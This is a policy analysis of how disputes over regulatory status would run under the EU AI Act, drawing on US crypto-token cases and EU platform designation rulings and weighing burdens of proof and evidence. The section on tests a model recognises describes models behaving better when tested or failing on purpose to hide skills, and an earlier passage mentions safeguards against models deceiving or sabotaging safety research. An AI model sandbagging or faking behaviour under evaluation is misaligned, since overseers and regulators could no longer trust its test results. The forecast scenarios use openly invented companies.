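The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, welcomed the proposal but objects that it has no clear enforcement mechanism and would still not give the FDA complete safety information on chemicals already in food (CSPI, 2026). Both criticisms are fair, since the shorter notice mostly covers what a substance is and how companies use it. Even so, the rule would fix the problem that Wright and colleagues could not overcome in New York. Once notice is mandatory, a company that sells a self-declared ingredient without notifying the FDA breaks a rule, unless an exception applies. The FDA can establish that violation without proving that the ingredient is unsafe.

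### Token promises checked against code

Token sellers were unusually easy to check because the programs that control many tokens are public. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, Cohney, Hoffman, Sklaroff and colleagues (2019) collected the white papers and contracts for the 50 token sales that raised the most money in 2017, then read the code to see whether it did what the sellers had promised.

Many sellers had not promised to protect buyers against self-dealing by insiders, and fewer had written such protection into their code than had promised it. A significant fraction had also kept an undisclosed power to change the token's rules, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that a network was "sufficiently decentralized".

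The study did not test whether the tokens were securities, and it covered only the largest sales of one boom year, which may not represent the rest. Code also can't reveal a developer's motive. A developer may have kept control to fix bugs and not thought to mention it. But anyone with the technical skill could have found that control in the public code before buying, without a subpoena. No comparable public record exists for a hiring tool or for the training run of a general-purpose model.

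### A category that OpenAI wrote itself

In February 2026 a dispute arose over a category from OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be and sets the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes it as the first model the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

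The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then released the model without some of the safeguards its framework required at that level. Fortune (2026) reports that the missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said the release violated California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's status as a large frontier developer, which depends on compute and revenue, was not at issue.

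OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. It had also applied other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

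OpenAI published the narrower reading alongside the model that benefited from it, which supports the critics' case. In OpenAI's favor, it had put the model in a high category and explained its reading in public, where a watchdog could find it. That looks more like a self-serving answer to a real ambiguity than like concealment, but the published documents do not show what OpenAI believed when it wrote the framework.

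Developers also choose how to measure the abilities that trigger a category. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, cites OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success, which errs towards the stricter category. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report that its model is less capable. Martino Lena argues that providers should have to disclose such choices in a common format.

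### Rivals and insiders

Outsiders working with public documents made most of these discoveries. Regulators made fewer, and in New York the state auditors had to correct the regulator. No rival company exposed any of the cases above. The closest to whistleblowers were audit workers who described their clients' behaviour to researchers without naming the clients.

It is understandable that competitors did not expose these cases. A food company that relies on its own safety findings has little reason to attack a competitor for doing the same, and an employer gains nothing from reporting another employer's hiring software. A vendor that has accepted high-risk status under the AI Act has more reason to complain. A 2021 study for the Commission, cited by appliedAI Institute, estimated that compliance for one product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.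 If a competitor sells a similar CV-ranking tool as exempt, the vendor loses customers to a cheaper product. The vendor also knows which features to look for, and its complaint could give an authority the "sufficient reason" it needs to open an evaluation under Article 80.

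## How a dispute over AI status is likely to run

No company has yet gone to court over its status under the AI Act. The closest precedents come from two other EU laws that impose heavy duties on digital platforms above a certain size. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", which other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to "very large online platforms", which at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. Under both laws the company reports its own figures and the European Commission then decides whether to designate it. A company that disagrees can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

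| Who sued | Argument | Result | Time from Commission decision to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | TikTok passes the thresholds but is not a gatekeeper | Lost, July 2024; appeal pending | 10 months |
| Zalando | Most of its users should not count | Lost, September 2025 | 28 months |
| Amazon | Online shops do not create systemic risks | Lost, November 2025 | 31 months |
| Meta and TikTok | The Commission set their supervision fees unlawfully | Won on legal form, September 2025 | 22 months |
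| Opera | Microsoft's Edge browser should be a gatekeeper service | Lost, September 2026 | 31 months |

### ByteDance tries to rebut a presumption

The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three thresholds. It must be worth at least €75 billion or have EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion a year for three years. Its platform must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and must have had them for three years. ByteDance's TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022.

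ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued in the same document that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September. ByteDance had also claimed that TikTok was a video-sharing service, not a social network, and that it had not passed the thresholds for long enough. In court it dropped both points and relied on three other arguments: most of its market value came from China and its EU turnover was low; TikTok's users also used Facebook and Instagram, so TikTok had not locked them in; and TikTok was a challenger whose format larger rivals were copying.

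In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the General Court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. Raising some doubt is not enough, but the company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively. ByteDance's evidence did not meet this standard. For example, the judges thought it natural that people who used Facebook before TikTok arrived would go on using both, so the overlap was weak evidence about TikTok's importance.

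The Commission had also made two mistakes. It had called ByteDance's low EU turnover irrelevant instead of weighing it with the other evidence, and it had never told ByteDance that it thought the company had an "ecosystem" of linked services, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* recounts. Neither mistake changed the result, because the Commission's other grounds were enough to support the designation. A company that contests its status in Luxembourg therefore has to defeat every ground that is sufficient to uphold the decision.

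ByteDance appealed. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, it argued that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not prove the Commission wrong outright (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. The judges do not have to follow the proposal and have not yet ruled.

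*The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) identifies two parts of Biondi's opinion that would matter to AI developers. Biondi would require a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. But Biondi also reads the DMA as obliging the Commission to open a full market investigation once a company's arguments meet the standard, which the Commission had treated as optional. Schrepel criticizes the overall result, and points out that in ordinary EU competition cases the authority carries the burden of proof and the company can produce evidence later.

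Some companies have rebutted the presumption. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser straight away, and every service that reached a market investigation escaped designation: Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising business, and Apple's iMessage. Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued over Edge, arguing that Windows users must go through it to download any other browser. Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, reports that the General Court found no error in the Commission's decision to accept Microsoft's arguments, although Edge had enough users to trigger the presumption.

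The Commission does not win every DMA case. In June 2026 the General Court partly sided with Meta (Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026)), though Apple lost a case the next month (Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026)).

### Zalando and Amazon dispute their size and the law

The Commission designated the German fashion retailer Zalando and Amazon's online shop as very large platforms on 25 April 2023. Both companies sued, with quite different arguments.

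Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers trade on its site. The General Court agreed that only the second activity made it an online platform. Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users, but it argued that only about 30 million counted, based on the other sellers' share of sales. Sales figures leave out users who viewed those sellers' products without buying any. According to Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*, the judges held that since Zalando could not tell which users had been exposed to those sellers, the Commission could count all of Zalando's users.

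Zalando also said that its curated range posed no "systemic risk" (heise online's *Classification as VLOP*). It complained that the EU had no common method for counting users, so companies could not apply the law consistently (Euronews, 2025). The court did not accept that the rules were too uncertain, and Zalando said it would appeal.

In February 2023, Amazon published a user figure above 45 million, and the next month it told the Commission that it met the DSA's size test. In the General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), it challenged the lawfulness of the category, not its own size. It argued that marketplaces did not cause the risks that the DSA's extra duties address, and that a marketplace was not a "system" and so could not create "systemic" risks. The judges accepted that the duties, which include paying for an independent audit, interfered with Amazon's freedom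 to conduct a business, but found the interference justified because EU legislators have wide discretion over choices of this kind.

In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed that in March 2024. ByteDance asked for similar relief and never got it. A company will therefore probably have to comply while its case lasts.

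### The Commission loses on legal form

Platforms designated under the DSA also pay a yearly fee, based partly on their user numbers, to cover the Commission's supervision costs. Meta and TikTok challenged the fees that the Commission set in November 2023. The General Court annulled the fee decisions on 10 September 2025 because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions. The DSA required it to use a delegated act, a general rule that Parliament or the Council can block.

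The companies' victory was modest, because the court left the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, and it did not say that the companies owed nothing.

The two rulings differ because the DSA requires the Commission to adopt a counting method for fees but only allows it to adopt one for designations. The lack of a method for designations therefore did not help Zalando. The AI Act is closer to the rule on designations. Article 53 allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act on how to calculate training compute for providers' technical documentation, but the Commission has so far explained its counting in guidelines. A developer that disputes the count would probably fail as Zalando did, unless the Commission treats its guidelines as binding. In that case, the fee rulings would give the developer a good argument.

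### What carries over from the token cases

The judges in the token cases looked at how an issuer had sold its token and gave little weight to names like "currency". Zalando likewise lost in Luxembourg despite stressing that it was mainly a retailer. A vendor that calls its ranking tool "preparatory" should expect the same treatment.

Companies' own publicity is likely to be evidence again. For high-risk systems this is almost automatic, because a provider's sales material helps to define the system's intended purpose. Publicity could matter for models too, because a developer may want to tell customers that its model matches the best on the market while telling the Commission that it lags behind, and officials can read both statements.

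Arguments that the law is unclear have also done badly. The fair notice defence did not excuse any of the token sales that judges found illegal, and Zalando's legal certainty argument, the nearest European equivalent, failed too.

Technology can change in ways that neither kind of test anticipated, but the consequences differ. Judges disagreed about how the Howey test applied to trading between strangers. If a distilled model stays under the compute threshold, the Commission can designate the model or change the threshold without waiting for a judge to interpret the rule more broadly. But it has to act, and officials can be slow for reasons unrelated to the law.

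Politics could interrupt enforcement in Europe as it did in the United States, but probably less abruptly. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules less than a month before they were due to apply. The US government has announced that it will join the social network X in trying to overturn a €120 million DSA fine (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). Nearly half of the companies with designated platforms are not American (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but US pressure has continued.

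The SEC's new leadership could end the Coinbase case by dropping it. Under the AI Act, a model that passes the threshold has its status by law, and only a successful rebuttal, a delegated act or new legislation can remove it. The Commission could still choose not to investigate closely. While that lasted, a company would be nearly as well off as after a dismissal, but the status would remain and a later Commission could enforce it.

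### Where Europe differs

The AI Act sets out its categories, exemptions and procedure before anyone enforces them. Token issuers had to infer the SEC's position from speeches and settlements, and some never learned it. An AI developer can read the threshold, the notification deadline and the consequences of losing a dispute in advance. The guidelines leave some gaps, but a developer will rarely be able to claim that a lawsuit was its first warning.

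In the token cases, the SEC sued and had to persuade a judge who decided the question afresh. In Luxembourg, the company sues, and the judges review a finding that the European Commission has already made. Justice Frankfurter thought Congress could have created this arrangement for the SEC.

Who has to prove a fact affects who loses when that fact is unknown. The SEC lost on the XRP sales in which buyers could not tell who was selling. The General Court let the Commission count all of Zalando's users when nobody could tell which of them had seen other sellers' goods. A numerical presumption strengthens this effect, because the company is presumed to be in the regulated category and has to supply the facts to rebut that.

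One regulator applies the rules for models, and challenges to its decisions go to the General Court, so a split like the one between Torres and Rakoff is much less likely to last. But for high-risk systems, authorities in 27 countries interpret the same exemption, and companies challenge their decisions in national courts.

Private lawsuits will probably matter less than they did for tokens. Token buyers could demand a refund if the sale should have been registered, which gave thousands of people a reason to sue, but the AI Act gives a rejected job applicant no right to damages. However, the Act is on the list of EU laws for which consumer organisations can bring collective actions, and national laws on unfair competition may let a vendor sue a rival that wrongly claims an exemption.

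A rival can also try to make the Commission impose a status. The court's headnotes, in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026), show that Opera's right to sue was one of the issues, and the judges also considered its arguments about Edge. An AI developer that has accepted systemic-risk status might try this if the Commission accepted a competitor's rebuttal. It would first have to learn of the decision, which is harder while the Commission publishes no list.

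Nobody has fought a case under the AI Act, so the three forecasts below are inferences from the Act's text, the European cases and the behaviour of regulators so far. The companies and dates in them are invented.

### A developer just under the line stays silent

Suppose the developer with 4,000 chips estimates 30% utilisation, which puts its model just below the threshold, at 0.92×10^25 operations. It records the estimate, releases the model in March 2027 and does not notify the Commission.

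Most likely, nobody will question the estimate. The AI Office has few staff, none of its publicly known questions has been about classification, and New York's experience suggests that complaints will be rare. This forecast is fairly reliable for about the next two years, if the model attracts no special attention.

If a challenge comes, it will probably start outside the AI Office. A former employee might use the whistleblower tool, or another regulator might pass on something it has found. In a different context, a Dutch privacy authority has already shared its findings on chatbots' voting advice with the Commission (Bertuzzi, 2025, *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*). The AI Office would then ask the developer for its estimate and the assumptions behind it.

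Suppose that officials compare the answer with the cloud provider's bill and conclude that the chips ran at 36% of peak, which gives 1.11×10^25 operations. The developer replies that the difference is repeated work, which the guidelines allow it to leave out. This reply may well succeed if the developer's logs separate the repeated work from the rest. If they do not, the developer, like Zalando, has a total that it cannot divide, and the Commission could reasonably count all of it.

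At this point both sides would have reasons to settle. The Commission prefers technical dialogue to formal decisions, and the developer could send a late notification and start meeting its duties. A fine looks unlikely, because the developer's estimate is 17% below the officials' figure, well inside the 30% margin that the guidelines allow, and the Commission would have to show intention or negligence. An email in which a manager asks for the utilisation figure to be "kept at 30" would make a fine more likely. The Commission could use it as evidence of intention, much as the SEC used Ripple's legal memos to argue that the company had been warned.

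If the developer refused to give way, the Commission could designate the model because the developer failed to notify and, in the alternative, because of the model's capabilities, so its case would not have to depend on how training compute is counted. After ByteDance, a court might uphold the decision on the second ground alone, without settling what counts as training compute. The developer would therefore have a better chance of winning if its model were not especially capable.

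A serious incident involving the model would make scrutiny much more likely. Raising the threshold would make it less likely, because a model trained with 1.11×10^25 operations would probably fall below the new threshold and officials would have little reason to pursue the old dispute.

### A developer argues that its model is not dangerous

A second developer plans to train a model using 3×10^25 operations and notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027. It does not dispute the number but argues that the model is harmless, because the developer has removed texts on dangerous biology and chemistry from the training data and will train the model to refuse harmful requests.

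The Commission will very probably reject this. Under its guidelines, safeguards do not count, so the model's refusals do not help the developer. The filtered data is a better argument, since the developer can argue that a model that never acquired certain knowledge is different from one trained to withhold it. The Commission can answer that a customer could train the missing knowledge back in, and that systemic risk also covers risks such as hacking and loss of control, which the filter does not address. The developer would have to answer all of these objections.

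A legal question about the standard of proof could help the developer a little. The General Court based the high standard in ByteDance on two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The AI Act contains the first but not the second, which appears only in the Commission's guidelines. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. If the Court of Justice rests the standard on "manifestly", AI developers can argue that they face a lower one. The Commission would reply that Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to "demonstrate" that its model does not present systemic risks, which could be more demanding than calling a presumption into question.

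The developer may also have to notify before it has a model to test, and forecasts will carry less weight than test results. Under Biondi's approach, which the courts might extend to the AI Act, the developer could not rely later on evidence that it left out of its notification.

The table shows how long the dispute would take if each stage lasted as long as it did for ByteDance.

| Stage | ByteDance | Developer, at the same pace |
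|---|---|---|
| Notification | 3 July 2023 | 1 March 2027 |
| Preliminary views | 26 July 2023 | 24 March 2027 |
| Decision | 5 September 2023 | 4 May 2027 |
| General Court ruling | 17 July 2024 | March 2028 |
| Advocate General's opinion | 15 October 2026 | June 2030 |
| Final judgment | Not yet | After June 2030 |

These dates are optimistic because the DMA gave the Commission 45 working days to decide, while the AI Act sets no limit, and because ByteDance got an expedited procedure in the General Court. At the pace of the Zalando and Amazon cases, the first ruling would come in late 2029 and a final one perhaps in 2032, when few people would still be using the model.

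The developer would have to meet the duties all that time, so most developers would probably complain but comply rather than sue. One might sue for the sake of its later models, which would face the same question. The case would not necessarily fail if the model became obsolete before the ruling. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) reproduces headnotes indicating that Technius, which runs the adult site Stripchat, still had an interest in challenging its designation, although Stripchat had lost very-large-platform status by then.

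If the developer sued, the Commission would probably win, but this is much less certain than the rejection itself. The General Court has faulted parts of the Commission's reasoning even when it upheld the result, and Meta's partial win shows that the result can change too. A challenge to the threshold's legality would probably fail, as Amazon's challenge to the DSA category did. The developer could also argue that the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary and that it has not done so since 2023. Amazon had no such argument, and no court has considered one.

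A different kind of argument would change this forecast. The DMA rebuttals that succeeded concerned a service's weight in the market. Microsoft showed that Edge mattered less than one would expect from its user numbers, without having to show that it could do no harm. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to argue that its model trails the leading models by a wide margin. This could well succeed for a model just above the threshold, and the Commission might be glad to have one fewer model to supervise.

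### Two authorities disagree about a hiring tool

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool launches it in January 2028, claims the exemption for preparatory tasks and registers it. After a complaint, the Austrian authority reads the vendor's written assessment, accepts that recruiters look at every CV and closes the case. A rejected applicant then complains in Denmark. The Danish authority tests the tool, finds that recruiters rarely read past the first 40 names and orders the vendor to meet the high-risk requirements. The vendor replies that Austria has already cleared the tool.

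A favourable reply from an authority has little legal force. Article 80 requires authorities to share only their findings against a system, and the view of an authority that finds nothing wrong does not bind anyone. A vendor with several favourable replies can still lose the whole EU market because of one adverse finding.

Most vendors would give way here, either by removing the score, as in the version of the tool that only fills in a table, or by accepting high-risk status and doing the paperwork. The dispute would then end in the summer of 2028 without going to court, and possibly without a published decision.

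Suppose it holds out, Denmark bans the tool in October 2028, and Austria objects. The Commission would have to decide between them by about April 2029. It would probably side with Denmark, because the tool evaluates people and the Act excludes profiling from the exemption. EU data protection law offers a partial precedent. The Irish authority did not propose to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but other authorities objected, the board that settles such disputes sided with them, and in 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion. The case shows that a lenient home regulator offers limited protection, though it does not prove that the stricter authority always wins.

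The vendor could still go to two courts. It could ask the General Court to annul the Commission's decision if it could show that the decision concerned it directly and individually. It could also challenge the ban before a Danish court, which could ask the Court of Justice what "preparatory task" means. The Court of Justice might not answer until 2031, but its answer would bind every authority and court in the EU.

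The dispute over the hiring tool is therefore the most likely of the three to produce a lasting ruling, though it probably involves the least money. The Second Circuit never ruled on token resales, because the companies settled or the SEC changed its mind. The Commission would not be a party to the Danish case, so it could not end the case by dropping it. The vendor could end it by settling with the Danish authority, but a competitor or a trade association might want the question answered and pay for the case to continue.

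The direction of this forecast is more certain than its details. The profiling rule is clear about scores for named applicants, but the guidelines are still a draft and no authority has used Article 80. With a less obvious product, such as a filter that sorts applicants by whether they hold a lorry licence, the Commission could side with either country. The dispute between the two authorities could not arise if the AI Office supervised the tool, and the Danish authority would have nothing to enforce if the grace period for older systems covered it.

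## Who should have to prove what, and with which evidence

In each of the three forecasts, the outcome depended on who had to prove a fact that was hard to establish, such as how much of the chips' work was repetition or how far recruiters read down a ranking.

Rules of proof must settle who loses if the evidence is inconclusive (the burden), how convincing that side's evidence must be (the standard), and what counts as evidence. The AI Act settles some of this for models but almost none for high-risk systems.

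### Burdens and standards now in use

In its civil cases the SEC had to show that a token was more likely than not a security, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. But an issuer that claimed an exemption from registration had to prove that it qualified. The Supreme Court set that rule in 1953, in a case about Ralston Purina, a feed company that had offered shares to its staff. The SEC therefore had to prove that Telegram had sold securities, while Telegram had to prove that its sale was private.

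Some claims in US law need "clear and convincing" proof, which means they must be shown to be highly probable. Courts avoid giving a number, but 75% is a common rule of thumb. In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to apply this standard to employers that classify staff as exempt from overtime pay. The employer only has to prove that the exemption more likely than not applies. Like the CV vendor, the employer decides the status itself and defends the decision only if someone objects.

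EU law has no fixed hierarchy of standards of proof. In a 2023 judgment on a blocked merger of two British mobile networks, the Court of Justice held that the Commission had to show that harm to competition was more likely than not. It rejected the stricter test that the General Court had used.

The AI Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" from a provider that contests systemic-risk status. This phrase describes the quality of the submission but does not set a probability that the provider must prove. The Commission's guidelines add the word "manifestly", which the General Court has read strictly in the gatekeeper cases. For the Article 6(3) exemption, the Act sets neither a burden nor a standard of proof. National courts will probably apply their own rules, so the same CV tool could face a stricter test in one country than in another.

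### The error-cost rule

A regulator can wrongly put a product in the strict category or wrongly exempt one that belongs there. Let p be the probability that the product belongs in the category, C1 the harm from wrongly including it and C2 the harm from wrongly exempting it.

If the regulator covers the product, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C1. If it exempts the product, its expected loss is p × C2. Covering is the better choice when

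p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly covering a model wastes €5 million on compliance and wrongly exempting one causes €45 million of harm on average. The regulator should then cover a model if the chance that it belongs in the category is above 5/50, or 10%. At 20%, covering it has an expected cost of €4 million and exempting it €9 million. At 5%, the expected costs are €4.75 million and €2.25 million, so the regulator should exempt it.

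Every combination of burden and standard of proof sets a threshold, whether or not legislators considered the costs. In the table, "clear and convincing" means 75%.

| Who must prove its case, and how strongly | The product is covered if p exceeds | This makes sense if wrongly exempting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, clear and convincing | 75% | A third as much as wrongly covering |
| Regulator, more likely than not | 50% | The same |
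| Provider, more likely than not | 50% | The same |
| Provider, clear and convincing | 25% | Three times as much |
| Provider, 90% certainty | 10% | Nine times as much |

The strict standard set by "manifestly" is therefore defensible if the Commission thinks that missing a dangerous model does several times more damage than supervising a harmless one, but the guidelines do not make that argument.

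The burden of proof matters a good deal in real disputes, even though the two 50% rows differ only when the evidence is exactly balanced. Often nobody has any evidence on the decisive point, as with Zalando's user numbers.

### When the costs are guesses

When the costs are uncertain, a regulator can use their averages, as long as the costs do not depend on how likely the product is to belong to the category. If wrongly exempting a model is equally likely to cost €10 million or €80 million, the average is €45 million and the line stays at 10%. Working out a separate line for each figure (33% and 6%) and averaging the two would wrongly give about 20%.

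Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose a wrongly exempted model usually does €5 million of harm but has a 1% chance of doing €4 billion. The average is again about €45 million, nearly all of it from the disaster. If the chance is really 0.1%, the average falls to €9 million and the line rises to 36%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, so the rule cannot produce a precise figure for the most capable models, but it can show which guess a proposed standard depends on.

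The rule is more practical for hiring software. The 2021 study for the Commission put the first-year cost of compliance at roughly €0.3 million for a company with 50 employees. If a wrongly exempted CV tool causes about that much harm, the threshold is 50%. If it causes three times as much, the threshold is 25%.

C1 also varies with the company. A large developer can absorb €5 million, but a small one may abandon the model, which would also hurt its customers. If these losses raise C1 to €45 million, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%.

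### When only the provider knows

A regulator that is unsure can also ask for evidence. Suppose the AI Office thinks a model has an 8% chance of being above the compute threshold. Under the first set of costs, it should not impose a status, but leaving the model alone still has an expected cost of €3.6 million. If a request for the logs costs all parties €50,000 in total and answers the question, it is worth sending whenever the probability exceeds about one in 900. Officials should therefore need much less evidence to ask for documents than to impose a status.

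A refusal to answer is also informative. Suppose the AI Office asks 100 developers like this one for logs, and eight of them are above the threshold. None of the eight can honestly show that it is below. If 90% of the other 92 send proof, about 17 developers stay silent, including those eight. The probability that a silent developer is above the threshold is then 47%, up from 8% before the request.

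That inference gets weaker if honest companies also have reasons to keep quiet. If only half of the 92 respond, the figure is 15%. If a fifth respond, it is just under 10%, and the AI Office should not treat silence as proof. Good protection for trade secrets therefore helps the regulator as well as the companies, because it gives honest companies less reason to keep quiet.

The provider should have to prove the facts that only it holds, such as its compute and test results. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a small developer cannot see its rivals' files. The Commission receives the notifications, so it should have to supply the comparison.

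*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) offers a model for sharing such material. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, it lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents that the accused company itself may not see. No equivalent rule covers a provider that is only disputing its status.

Lawyers also disagree about what a provider has to prove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the status but not sufficient, so a model with near-perfect guardrails might fall outside it. Tests of the guardrails would then be central evidence. On the Commission's view, safeguards do not count, which would make those tests irrelevant. The Commission's reading is easier to apply, and it avoids giving the lighter status to a model whose guardrails a customer could later remove.

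### Grading the evidence

| Evidence | What it shows | How a company could game it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | Operations used in each run | Leave out a run, or label it an experiment | High if they cover every chip |
| Cloud invoices | Chips rented, and for how long | Split the work among several clouds | High as a ceiling, low as an exact figure |
| Benchmark scores | Skill at set tasks | Test a weak version, or make little effort | High scores strong, low scores weak |
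| Outside evaluations | Skill and behaviour, as a third party saw them | Restrict access or time, or pick a friendly tester | Depends on access and independence |
| User numbers | Reach | Choose a favourable way of counting | High for reach, none for skill |
| Marketing | The uses and skills a company promises | Rewrite it once an inquiry starts | High against the company, low in its favour |
| Instructions for use | The official purpose | Exclude uses that the sales team promotes | Low on their own |
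| Deployment records | What customers actually do | Keep none, or pick well-behaved customers | High for hiring tools |

A record deserves more trust if its author made it for a purpose unrelated to regulation. A cloud company writes an invoice to get paid, and has no reason to help its customer stay under a regulatory threshold. A statement also deserves more trust if it hurts the company that made it, which is why the marketing in the token cases was damaging and the disclaimers were nearly worthless as evidence.

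Critics of the reach criterion sometimes undervalue user numbers. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, points to risks such as bias, which become systemic when very many people use a model. The number of users is direct evidence for those risks, but it has no bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Deployment records are the best evidence on the CV tool because they could show whether recruiters open the applications at the bottom of the list. But employers hold most of these records, and the records contain applicants' personal data. An authority could ask employers for counts of opened applications, without applicants' names.

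### Tests that a model recognises

Capability tests are less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it might behave better than usual or hide a skill by failing on purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among three reasons why tests on a finished model are insufficient. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, since its business is testing models and it is preparing to work inside AI companies, but evaluation awareness is a real problem.

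A model cannot fake a skill it lacks, so a high score is good evidence of high-impact capabilities unless the developer trained the model on the test questions. A low score may mean only that the model performed below its ability or that the tester gave up early. Regulators can therefore rely more on high scores to put a model in the strict category than on low scores to let it out. A provider that offers low scores should have to show that it tried hard to get high ones, and should count each task the model refuses as a success, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

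### Verifying declared compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research service, contains the most detailed proposal so far. It recommends that every provider report two compute estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. The regulator could add a third, based on energy use, and check whether the three estimates disagree.

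The method would be better at catching crude lies than at settling cases near the threshold. Legitimate estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible in itself. Our developer's two figures, 0.92×10^25 and 1.08×10^25, would pass, although they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The company also supplies both figures, so it could make them agree if it were determined to cheat.

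Records from the cloud provider would be better, but they usually set only an upper limit. An invoice for 4,000 chips over 90 days shows that the developer used no more than 3.08×10^25 operations, but not whether it passed 10^25. To determine that, officials would also need activity data from the chips. Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act lets officials demand this data from cloud providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and providers would object that their customers' workloads are confidential. The records are also much less independent when the provider and the developer belong to the same group.

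Their fallback is voluntary: a developer could ask its cloud provider for the records and submit them as proof. This would suit an honest company near the threshold. It would do nothing about a company that says nothing, for which they suggest:

- requiring cloud companies to identify very large customers, as banks must
- keeping a map of large computing clusters and their owners
- investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute
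- protecting whistleblowers at developers and cloud companies

The third suggestion would take the least work, and the AI Office could start with public benchmark results. But better training methods also produce models that perform well for their compute, so an unusually good result is only a reason to ask the provider about it.

Engineers hope to replace trust in developers' reports with cryptographic proof. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which would solve the hard problem of proving that a developer did not train a model above a threshold. The developer's chips would issue receipts for everything they ran, without revealing the contents, and the receipts would have to add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Erben and colleagues say that the technology for end-to-end verification is not available yet and would need chipmakers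 and governments around the world to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that companies report.

### Qualified and independent evaluators

Outside testers could check claims about capability, if companies let them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that testers often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

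The Commission has been more specific about the tests it orders itself. Under its July 2026 regulation, it can demand a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, and up to the same access as the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider shared ownership, shared staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argued in its comments on the draft that the depth of access affects the rigour of an evaluation and people's confidence in it.

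The AI Office is writing separate criteria for evaluators that providers hire. The office presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need the right expertise and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts had some concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change.

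Since September, the debate has moved to evaluators who work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies have committed to giving outsiders employee-like access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that companies not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to the findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

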